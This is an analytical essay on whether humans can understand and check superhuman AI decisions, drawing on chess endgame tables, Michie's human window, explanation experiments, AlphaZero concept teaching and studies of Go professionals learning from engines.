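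Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, distinguishes this from a more familiar idea, Vingean unpredictability, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Nobody can predict exactly where a much stronger chess program will move, because anyone who could would play just as well by copying the predictions. This argument is sound, but it has no direct bearing on explanation, since students regularly follow proofs they could never have found, and a beginner can verify a three-move checkmate that only a master would have spotted.

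Yudkowsky also argues in the 2016 essay that psychological explanations of chess programs have become useless. People used to say that a program didn't understand the centre or liked to move its queen. In his view, the only explanation left for a modern program's move is that the program chose it because it leads to a win. But he is talking about the program's habits, and reasons in the position can still explain more than that. For example, "The ladder works, so these stones are lost" is a good explanation whichever program made the move.

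The best reply to the air conditioner example is that, in its 2015 version, Yudkowsky specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. The example therefore shows that people may not recognise a good solution unaided, not that an explanation would fail. Somebody could teach the 11th-century householders how the machine works by ordinary methods, starting by letting them feel a pump grow hot as it compresses air, though this might take weeks.

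A missing fact can be the easiest gap to close. If a system flags a prescription and the doctor can't see why, it may be enough to say that the new drug blocks the enzyme that clears the old one. No single fact would explain Move 37, because Go players already know all the rules and every consequence follows from them. They lack the judgement that the engine developed by training on millions of games, so a superhuman move may be harder to explain than an air conditioner.

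Part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds despite this reply. The doctor can look up the enzyme, but in a new field there may be nothing to look up, and one unfamiliar fact may rest on fifty others. A reviewer can check a line of Go against the rules, but has no such rules for a claim about chemistry or human behaviour and needs either an experiment or someone to trust. Yudkowsky expects richer domains, whose rules people don't fully know, to produce more of these baffling strategies than Go does.

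### Are some explanations beyond everyone?

Yampolskiy (2019) goes further in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. His several arguments differ a good deal in strength.

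One argument is that a short account must leave something out, because a neural network's decision can depend on billions of numbers and a full report of them is just a copy of the network. Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. There are fewer short strings than long ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. That is true, but it proves only that some strings resist compression, not that the reason for any particular decision is one of them. The compression argument also treats an explanation as a record of the computation, but the reason a move is right can be far shorter than the computation that found it.

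Later work makes the compression argument more rigorous and shows more clearly where it stops. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation much simpler than the whole model must disagree with it on some inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality which says, leaving out some small terms, that

(how poorly the system predicts the right output) + (length of a completely faithful explanation) ≥ (complexity of the right output, given the input).

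Complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the output. If the right outputs are complex and the system is good, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts that matter for the application.

Neither theorem rules out a short reason for a Go move. Specifying one of 361 points takes at most nine bits, so Suzuki and Wang's inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation of a single move. With unlimited time, a short program could play Go perfectly by trying every continuation to the end, so perfect Go has low Kolmogorov complexity. But Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result ignores computing time, which is limited for any Go player.

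Rao also proves that explanations which only have to hold near one input can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. But Rao counts any simpler function that gives nearly the same outputs as an explanation. A constant meets that definition close enough to a given input, so "Black has a 40% chance of winning" would count. The theorem is about approximating the engine's evaluations and doesn't cover the reasons for them.

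Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 are out of reach because nobody has scored that high, but he has no way to measure the IQ a concept requires. He points out that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but they can write things down to get around that limit. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements about the natural numbers have no proof in a given formal system. That can't apply to who wins from a given position in a game of limited length, because checking every continuation eventually gives the answer.

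Yampolskiy's best point is that an accurate explanation may be too long for anyone to survey, and counting the lines in his own chess example supports it. In that example, a program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. He treats this as an ideal explanation because it proves the decision was correct. The proof is a single line that is easy to check if every reply is forced, but it grows to 177,147 lines if the defender has three replies to each of the first eleven moves.

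But the ladder is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, and so is one version of his own example about loans. A bank's network uses a hundred facts about an applicant, and the explanation mentions only two. Yampolskiy calls this inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. Suppose, however, that the applicant's income and debts would have led to a refusal whatever the other 98 facts were. Then those two facts are a complete reason for the refusal, just as the zone in a life-and-death proof is complete although it leaves out most of the board. The main question is how often such a small set of sufficient facts exists, and Yampolskiy's arguments don't settle it.

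He warns that almost understanding something is very different from understanding it. In a sharp position, one overlooked defence reverses the result, so a reviewer who has followed 95% of the argument may be completely wrong.

Yampolskiy also considers a system that limits itself to decisions it can explain, but he objects that it would no longer make the best decisions, which could itself be unsafe. Go provides a small test of this trade-off. An engine trained in the usual way picks any winning move, however long the proof. Shih and colleagues trained a network to prefer quick wins instead, and the number of dictionary problems their solver could prove rose from 36 to 68 out of 106. In one problem from their later study, however, a version of the solver saved its group by sacrificing two stones and settling for a smaller area. Cho's book treats that answer as a failure because another move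 also lives and keeps more territory. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision, and a reviewer might gladly give up a few points for a move whose safety anyone can check.

### Concepts that only machines have

Been Kim, who studies how to interpret AI systems, is more hopeful. Her conference talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) describes two overlapping circles, H for the concepts humans have and M for those machines have. She places Move 37 in the part of M outside H, which contains what only machines know. People can perhaps understand the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but they don't know how to generalise it. She compares this to the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and love that grows slowly. To explain it to a foreigner, she would have to explain a good deal of Korean culture.

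Kim proposes that people enlarge H by learning from machines, and the chess grandmasters in her team's study improved after seeing an engine's choices. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which she co-wrote, proposes coining new words for concepts that humans and machines don't yet share.

If a new concept lets a listener judge positions after 10 plies instead of 20, the number of lines in the illustration above falls from 59,049 to 243, which is a larger reduction than any improvement in the explanation's wording could achieve.

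The strongest reply is that learning a concept's name doesn't teach someone to use it. Foreigners can learn the word *jeong* in a second, but they need years to use it as a Korean would. A Go player likewise has to recognise a new concept in unfamiliar positions before it shortens any line, which probably requires a lot of practice. The two circles also suggest that an engine's knowledge comes in pieces that people can learn one at a time, which may be true of some of it. But Kim's team first tested whether another program could learn each candidate concept, and discarded 96% of them. Success with the rest is little evidence of whether people could learn the concepts that failed.

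Members of her audience raised two more difficulties. One said that people who learn a hard concept often slip back into an easier, wrong version of it, as researchers do when they misread p-values. Kim had no solution to this. For a reviewer, it could be worse than ignorance, since someone who has half learned a machine's concept may confidently approve a bad move. The other said that however much people learn, the concepts they still lack may include some that are very important for safety. Kim agreed that M and H will never coincide, and said that current human intelligence may be unable to understand some things. In her view, people therefore have to choose which concepts to learn. They will have to do this without knowing which concepts the next flagged move will depend on.

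## What happened when the perfect move was known but the reason was not?

A Go player who can't follow an engine's evaluation can suspect that the engine is wrong. In chess endings with only a few pieces left, there is no such doubt, because programmers have worked out the result of every position with certainty and stored the answers in endgame tables, which anyone can look up online. A table gives the best move but no reason for it, so people can know that a move is right and still not understand it.

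### How programmers build a table

The program works backwards from checkmate. It lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and gives the number 0 to each position where Black is already checkmated. Positions from which White can reach one of those in a single move get the number 1. When it is Black's turn, a position gets a number only if every legal move leads to a position that already has one, because a single escape would save Black. If d is the number of plies to mate, the rules for positions that White wins are

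White to move: d = 1 + (the smallest d that White can reach)

Black to move: d = 1 + (the largest d that Black can reach).

Suppose it is Black's turn, with only a king against White's king and queen. Black has two legal moves, and White can checkmate after either. Both moves lead to positions numbered 1, so this position gets a 2. If White can move to this position from an earlier one and has no faster win, the earlier position gets a 3. The program repeats these steps until it can't number any more positions. It numbers Black's wins in the same way, and every position left without a number is a draw.

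King and queen against king has about 37,000 positions, not counting mirror images, and each additional piece multiplies the total by about sixty. In 2012, researchers in Moscow finished the tables for seven pieces, which cover about 424 trillion positions.

A finished table in effect contains every line that a complete explanation would need, with repeated positions merged. A programmer can explain exactly how any number in it was calculated and check it against the numbers for neighbouring positions.

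### Masters against the table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a table for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook to a conference in Toronto. It held about four million positions, and the side with the queen wins apart from a few special cases. Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against the table (Michie and Johnston, *The Creative Computer*, 1984). They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winning.

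Chess players learn that the defender in the queen-versus-rook ending must never separate the king and rook, because the king protects the rook from the queen. The table's moves separated them repeatedly, because this made the defence last longer. Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind these moves, but the only answer each time was that the move was in the table. Like other rules of thumb, the players' rule was usually right but did not specify its exceptions, and a perfect defender could play towards them.

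Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who learns from a giant table of this kind that a certain pattern from an instrument indicates a certain compound. If the chemist asks how the table's makers arrived at that entry, even an exact account of how they built the table would add little to the chemist's understanding. So the problem can arise wherever people store correct answers without the reasoning that connects them, though few fields outside games have answers as certain as Thompson's.

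Larger tables contain much longer wins. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed endings with six pieces, including rook and knight against two knights, which experts had thought was a draw. He found a position where White needs 243 moves to force the first decisive capture. Thompson and Peter Karrer later showed that mate from that position takes 262 moves. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, who played through the moves, said that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

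Krabbé was describing an experience and had not tested anyone. A grandmaster would surely understand the last few moves, after White has won a knight. Some of the strangeness also arises because Stiller's table minimised the number of moves to the next decisive capture, so at move 243 White takes a knight and misses a slightly faster mate. A person would often prefer a slow, simple win to the shortest one, but no simpler plan can reach that first capture sooner, since Black can always hold out for 243 moves. A short rule might still cover the whole sequence, as one does for a ladder in Go, but nobody has found one.

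Strong players can also fail to convert much shorter wins. In *A Game That Outlasted the Day (2)*, Golubenko, a trainer certified by the international chess federation, describes a game from the 2026 Estonian team championship in which he had a queen and pawn against a queen. He was sure he was winning, but the game ended in a draw after 228 moves under the rule that stops play after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move. According to ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day*, he learned only when he consulted the tables afterwards that the final position was mate in 39, and how hard the win was.

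### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, took the Toronto games as a warning that applied well beyond chess. Researchers in machine learning wanted programs to deliver more information, or deliver it more accurately, cheaply or quickly. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, considered a further aim, that the user should be able to understand the information.

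A program can play the chess endgame of queen against rook by searching, which needs almost no memory, or by looking up each move in a stored table, which needs almost no calculation. The searching program stores only the rules of chess and has to work through the continuations to the end of the game. According to van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Michie called such a program human-intelligible but not human-executable. A person can easily check that it is correct but can't carry out its search, because short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves. The table is human-executable but not human-intelligible, since anyone could look up a move in a printed version, as in a telephone directory, without knowing what the move is for.

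Between these extremes, Michie saw a range of "equally complete and correct machine representations" that rely on calculation and memory to different degrees. The human window is the part of this range where people can both understand a program and execute it themselves. They can use a program's knowledge only if they don't have to remember or calculate too much.

One way to fit within the window is to divide the ending into subgames, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The player then has to remember only a handful of goals and calculate only as far as the next one. Because the number of lines multiplies with depth, several short searches involve far fewer lines than one long one. This method is safe only if every position that meets the goal is a win for White, which a programmer can check by looking up all of those positions in a table.

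Michie considered it an open question whether a given task has a human window. Van Emden and Vellino point out that programs in the middle of the range also make economic sense when both memory and processing are expensive. But even the cheapest computers can now store the whole table for queen against rook, so programmers no longer have a financial reason to choose a form that people can follow.

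Michie's practical concern was supervision. One of his examples was a rolling mill that the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put under computer control in the 1970s, keeping its operators on to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the line was doing. According to van Emden and Vellino, they were tempted to step in when the computer was working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when it wasn't. Their job was harder than Berliner and Day's because nobody had a table of correct decisions for the mill, so they had to judge the computer as well as understand it.

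### A specialist and two bishops

To find the limits of the human window, Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie looked for "ultra-complex" problems, which have so many combinations that no adequate human skill could exist. Their first candidate was the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Since 1851 chess players had believed that the defender could hold out by setting up a fortress, a formation that the attacker can't break. Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to win the knight or give mate.

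Michie and Hayes-Michie report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988) that A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending and then took a test on it. He could not master all of it, but they judged that he had achieved "at least partial mastery". So a dedicated specialist could learn much about an ending that its investigators had suspected was beyond human skill. But he was only one person, and few reviewers could put that much effort into a single type of decision.

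A player can also play an ending well without being able to explain it. Michie and Hayes-Michie think experts are nearly always wrong to believe they can state the rules they use. In their view, the more complex the skill, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert. Experts therefore teach apprentices mostly through carefully ordered examples. Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks much the same about how Go players learn from engines.

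Roycroft's partial success persuaded the two researchers to move on to a harder ending, queen against two bishops, with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases of play. This would be a minimal explanation, since a phase needs only a beginning, an end and a purpose. Three grandmasters replied, and all three asked that nobody use their comments publicly.

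Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters. Grandmasters may ignore a researcher's letter for many other reasons, so the ten who didn't reply are poor evidence of that. The three who replied are more interesting, because they had the complete, perfect line and still didn't want to put their names to an account of it.

### What patient experts got out of the tables

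The English grandmaster John Nunn had more success. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books based on Thompson's tables, covering more than twenty endings. Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, calls the books ground-breaking and credits them with correcting old theory, identifying new patterns and making the theory easier to use in real games. Nunn ended the series confident that writers would go on explaining endings "in more human friendly terms".

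His books are good evidence that a table can contain rules nobody has stated and that an expert can find some of them, but weaker evidence about how much of a table such rules can cover. A complete set of rules has been hard to write even for king and pawn against king, one of the first endings that chess players learn, which has only about 82,000 positions with White to move. In about 76% of the positions where Black is to move and White is winning, White can win simply by running the pawn up the board. Haworth reports that programmers who tried to write rules for all the rest kept finding positions that their growing list did not cover. In one study, a master missed a win in this ending.

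Players don't need a complete list, because they can combine rules with calculation. Haworth notes that a player who can win every position up to p plies from the end, and can search q plies ahead, can win from p + q plies away. A rule with exceptions therefore does little harm to a player who can calculate far enough to notice the exceptions, but it is more dangerous for a reviewer who has learned the rule from an explanation and can't calculate at all.

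Researchers also tried to have machines extract the rules. Early programs condensed chess endings into decision trees, which sort positions by a series of questions about their features. The trees were much smaller than the tables, but chess experts still found them too complicated to understand. A rule short enough to print may still be useless to the people it is for, so Michie wanted to test rules on people.

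### Does reading the machine's rule help?

Michie called his most demanding standard ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if it gives people what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of rules, and they then perform measurably better at the task. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration, in which people classified new examples more accurately after reading a theory that a program had learned.

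Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether such a theory could also do damage. They define its explanatory effect as

(average accuracy after studying the explanation) − (average accuracy after learning from the examples alone).

The explanation is beneficial if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative.

The game was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has its own human window problem. One program, given only the rules, learned to win in two moves by choosing a move that leaves the opponent unable to win at once or to stop the player from winning next turn. To apply this rule, a player has to check every possible reply. A second program, MIPlain, also had the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule was to choose a move that leaves the player with two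 pairs and the opponent with none. Both rules are correct, but a player can apply the second by counting pairs. MIPlain's rule for winning in three moves was to make one pair, which the opponent has to block, so that the two-move rule works after the block.

Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on London undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

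The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming nine territories, and the winner is the first to hold all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The positions in the two games correspond exactly, but most people don't notice. Each participant tried to find the best move in 15 positions, five each that could be won in one, two and three moves. After working through some training examples, participants took a second test on the same positions, rotated and flipped.

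During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct, but only half also saw MIPlain's reason, in words and pictures, with a comparison showing why the other move failed. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose first scores were near the average, with 29 in each group.

For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better on the second test than the group that had seen only the right answers (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in three moves, the two groups started level, but the group with explanations did worse afterwards (p = 0.005). This happened even though MIPlain's three-move rule was correct and tiny by the standards of chess or Go, and the explanation followed it faithfully.

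Ai and colleagues account for this with what they call a cognitive window, which has two conditions. An explanation doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it, which fits the one-move wins, where the rule is to complete a line. An explanation does harm if the rule is too complex to learn, because people then pick up only part of it.

They measure complexity by the number of different rule sets a learner would have to tell apart. With m templates for a rule, p basic concepts, at most j conditions in each clause and n clauses, this is

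mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

For this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so n clauses allow 32ⁿ rule sets. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the online group could manage about two clauses and a separate group of students about four. Four clauses allow about a million rule sets, while the seven clauses in the three-move rule allow about 34 billion.

This limit is less secure than the result it explains. The researchers derived it from the same participants' answers, so it still needs to be tested on new data. The evidence of a benefit for two-move wins is also fairly weak. It would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, whereas the harm for three-move wins would. The student group couldn't settle the matter because only nine students had suitable starting scores, and only two of those nine were without explanations.

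The written answers suggest that people can sometimes choose the right move without being able to describe the win. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins met the researchers' standard for a good one. Yet students who had seen the explanations chose the right move in 74% of the three-move positions they were asked about, even though the researchers had preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves. A decision isn't necessarily a guess just because the reviewer can't repeat the reason for it.

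The experiment tested teaching, so participants had to remember the rule later. A reviewer can keep the explanation on the screen while deciding, and so should have less to remember. Doctors and engineers also have concepts from their own fields that newcomers to the Island Game lacked, so explanations will become too complex for them at a different point. The risk of harm is more likely to apply to reviewers as well, because a partly learned rule can mislead people in any field.

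Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a complex rule in smaller pieces, starting with short explanations of its sub-goals. They also suggest having the machine find each learner's mistakes and reteach those parts. This approach would work only for knowledge that already comes in pieces. MIPlain's knowledge did, because its designers had given it the concept of a pair. The designers of the original AlphaGo and of KataGo also supplied a few Go concepts, such as liberties and ladders. AlphaZero's network started with only the rules and the position on the board, so anyone who wants to teach from it has to find the pieces first.

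## Can a superhuman player's knowledge be taught to people?

AlphaZero developed many familiar chess concepts without being given any. In 2022 Tom McGrath and colleagues found them in its network, but they looked mainly for concepts with human names and left much of the network uninterpreted. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for ideas that people might not have and tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best chess players, all of whom improved. The study, published in PNAS in 2025, is the best evidence so far that people can learn a superhuman player's own ideas.

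### Finding a concept that has no name

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The layer that Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 of them. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, called a direction, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

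To find the weights, they compare lines of play. From a given position, AlphaZero's search produces the line it prefers and several worse ones. If z stands for the activations and v for the weights, the researchers look for weights that satisfy

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step, with as many weights as possible equal to zero. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) in a worse one. Weights of (1, 0, 0) would score the lines 0.9 and 0.3, so whatever the first number responds to might be the reason for the choice. Many other weights would also fit a single pair of lines, but adding more worse lines, which branch off at different points, rules most of them out. For a concept that good play avoids, such as leaving a piece undefended, the inequality is reversed.

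The method produces a list of weights with no name or meaning attached. Many of these lists are useless or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

First they tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned the concept more slowly. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts (Kim's talk gave 96%).

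The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns in the activations from AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights more accurately than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1%. A concept can pass this filter even if some people already know it, because the comparison covers only a sample of games.

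### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik (a former world champion), Dommaraju Gukesh (who became world champion in 2024), Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, where the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search, but gave no reasons in words. Finally, the players tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

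The paper reports percentages without saying which player got which score. The numbers of puzzles below follow from those percentages.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone would seldom produce such a gain, but the new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned something general about the test, for example that the answer was often a quiet move they would normally dismiss. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student network.

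One successful lesson involved a puzzle from the first round, in which the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In one of the lines that followed, White could therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the advance.

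After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that provoking the pawn was clever because it made one of Black's plans less effective and gave White's own pawns a target. So an expert can sometimes work out the reason for a line of play without further help from the engine. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the bishop manoeuvre is not new, but they think combining it with the queen sacrifice may be.

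Another lesson failed in a later puzzle, where AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board instead of winning back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero's line included the same reply, but AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The grandmaster had already seen the critical reply, so the disagreement was about how to evaluate the resulting position. A longer line might have settled it.

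The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final round and then chose something else. Schut and colleagues suggest that players followed old habits even when they had learned the concept. The grandmasters may also have had good reasons to choose differently. AlphaZero doesn't avoid long, complicated wins, whereas people often prefer a slightly worse move that leaves less room for error.

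The experiment tested whether players could find good moves, which is harder than approving or rejecting a move someone else proposes. It didn't test whether the lessons would help them notice when AlphaZero was wrong. The method could work in other fields where a system compares possible plans, such as courses of treatment. But people in those fields would need to judge where each plan leads, and few could practise on dozens of cases with known answers.

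### Did professional Go players improve?

Go players have had engines to learn from for about a decade, which makes professional Go a natural experiment on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move they calculated

gap = (win rate after the engine's choice) − (win rate after the player's move),

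using the open-source engine Leela Zero for both numbers. A gap of zero means that the player chose the engine's move or one just as good. The average was about 3.5 percentage points.

The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and began to narrow clearly only after Leela Zero was released in October 2017. Until then, professionals had seen only the moves AlphaGo played, including those in 50 games against itself that DeepMind published. With Leela Zero, they could see win rates, alternative moves and expected continuations for any position.

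Other things also changed in those years, so the researchers used South Korea's compulsory military service as a comparison. Players in the army had little time for Go and no powerful computer. After October 2017, the gap per move over each player's first 50 moves shrank by 0.28 percentage points more for players with access to engines than for those in the army. Before AlphaGo, military service had made no significant difference, which suggests that army life itself was not the cause.

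Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from engines' "reasoning processes" and not from their actions alone. Players got verdicts and lines of play from Leela Zero, but no reasons in words. They also got far more feedback than they had from AlphaGo, which had offered only a limited set of finished games. With Leela Zero, a professional could ask about every move of a game from the day before. We therefore can't tell from the timing whether players needed better explanations or just more answers.

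The evidence that AlphaGo's moves alone didn't help is also weaker than it looks. For the period between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, the comparison with players in the army gives an improvement of 0.08 points, but the margin of error extends from a slight decline to an improvement of 0.34, which would be larger than the effect after Leela Zero.

### How much is 0.28 percentage points?

A competitive player could read the same data as evidence that engines have taught professionals very little. An improvement of 0.28 is small compared with an average gap of 3.5. It also appears only in the first part of the game, since the curves for later moves coincide before and after the release of Leela Zero. Many players also studied with the engine used for scoring, so anyone who memorises the openings it rates highly will score well.

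In the paper, the average gap over roughly the first 150 moves of a game was 3.43 points per move for winners and 3.88 for losers, a difference of 0.45. The improvement of 0.28 points is more than half of that difference, so it is large enough to matter in competition, at least in the part of the game where it occurs.

The other figure comes from a 13-year-old professional who admitted using an engine during an online match in 2020. Over her first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games. Using the engine therefore improved her moves by 1.33 points on average, almost five times the benefit that other professionals got from studying with one. The ratio is very rough, because it rests on one match by one young player and nobody knows how many of the moves were the engine's. But if it is approximately right, years of study gave professionals only a small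 part of the improvement they could have got by copying the engine's moves during the game.

Other studies also find an improvement. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* summarises an analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which found that professionals' moves improved and that this helped them win. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves dating back to 1950. So the disagreement is mostly about what the players learned.

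### Reasons or copied openings?

If professionals had only memorised openings, the improvement should disappear once a game leaves the sequences they know. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, count each player's moves separately, so "moves 1–50" means roughly the first 100 moves of a game that lasts about 216, well beyond what most people would call an opening. But corner sequences recur from game to game, and some of those that engines popularised are more than 50 moves long. A player could fill most of the first 100 moves by copying two or three of them.

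Even a novel move may not show understanding, because the player could have copied it from an engine at home. Its novelty only rules out copying from earlier human games. A good test would ask professionals to choose and explain a move in positions that neither they nor their engines had analyzed, but the game records contain no such test.

Other evidence comes from the positions that professionals now choose to play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure how much the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They use KataGo to predict who will own each point, then add a stone at random and record which groups and contested areas change together. They repeat this many times to build a network of links, from which they calculate a single number called tension. When tension is high, a move in one area can affect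 several others, so a player can't deal with them one at a time.

Professionals have played games with more tension since 2016 than they did in 2000–2015, and the tension in their games is now close to that in Leela Zero's. The difference lasts into the middlegame, so it is more than a change of openings. General improvement doesn't explain it either, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Modern professionals seem to have learned to leave more of the board unsettled.

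But the rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point out that programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time. Those programs played like strong amateurs, so professionals had little reason to imitate them, and something else was probably raising the tension before 2016. That other cause may have continued after 2016, in which case engines account for only part of the rise.

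Professionals also still make more mistakes as the middlegame goes on and the fights accumulate. Shin and colleagues also found no improvement in the later part of the game. The two studies suggest that players have come to prefer some of the positions that engines rate highly, but have not learned to play them as well as the engines do. That would fit Wu's view that people absorb an engine's judgement slowly.

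The pattern is discouraging for a reviewer. Openings recur, so a player can look up the engine's evaluation and use it the next day, while positions after move 100 are nearly always new. A person who reviews the same kind of request every week is like a player studying openings, but many of the decisions that people most want a human to check are unusual.

### Who gains more, professionals or amateurs?

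Shin and colleagues ask whether engines help weaker or stronger players more, but they can't tell from their data, which cover only professionals. Cerioli and colleagues include amateurs, but only in games from 2018 and 2019, when everyone could already use an engine. Neither study shows whether amateurs improved after they started using engines, or whether the heaviest users improved more than others.

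Superhuman programs could help weaker players more than professionals, or the reverse. Before 2017, top professionals could discuss new strategies with one another, while a weaker player in a small town could not. Now both can consult the same superhuman program, which should help the weaker player catch up. But a professional may be better able to understand a move from the short line on the screen, as the grandmaster did when working out why the bishop move was clever.

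How much a player can learn from an engine also depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Cerioli and colleagues found that beginners play close to the previous stone, fight constantly and lose many stones. Many of their worst mistakes are probably sharp, so amateurs can learn a good deal from the engine's lines, though a decent human teacher could teach them the same thing. Professionals make few of these mistakes, and the ones they still make are harder to explain. Amateurs may therefore gain more than professionals from an engine's review, but learn less that a human teacher couldn't have taught them.

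This is only an inference, and controlled data would be easy to collect. Researchers could divide club players into three groups that review their games with an engine, with a teacher or alone, and compare their results after six months. Until somebody does this, we can infer little about how much review software teaches amateurs from the number who use it. Even a correct explanation can make novices worse, as the Island Game experiment showed.

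### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match. He took Black and started each game with two stones already on the board. The broadcast's analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning from that position, but his real chances were much lower, because the 99% applies only if both sides play at engine strength. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

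He had five hours a game, plus one overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model first sold in 2020. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, this setup reportedly let it consider 26,000 variations a move. He had the advantage in time as well as in stones, and KataGo could have used stronger hardware.

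KataGo won the first game. Its second move approached a corner from an unusual distance, and South Korea's national team coach, who was commentating, said he had never seen such a move in his life (Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용* describes the game). Shin Jinseo kept his lead until the middlegame, when he made a mistake at move 90. He then tried to capture a large white group in the centre, but it escaped and he eventually resigned.

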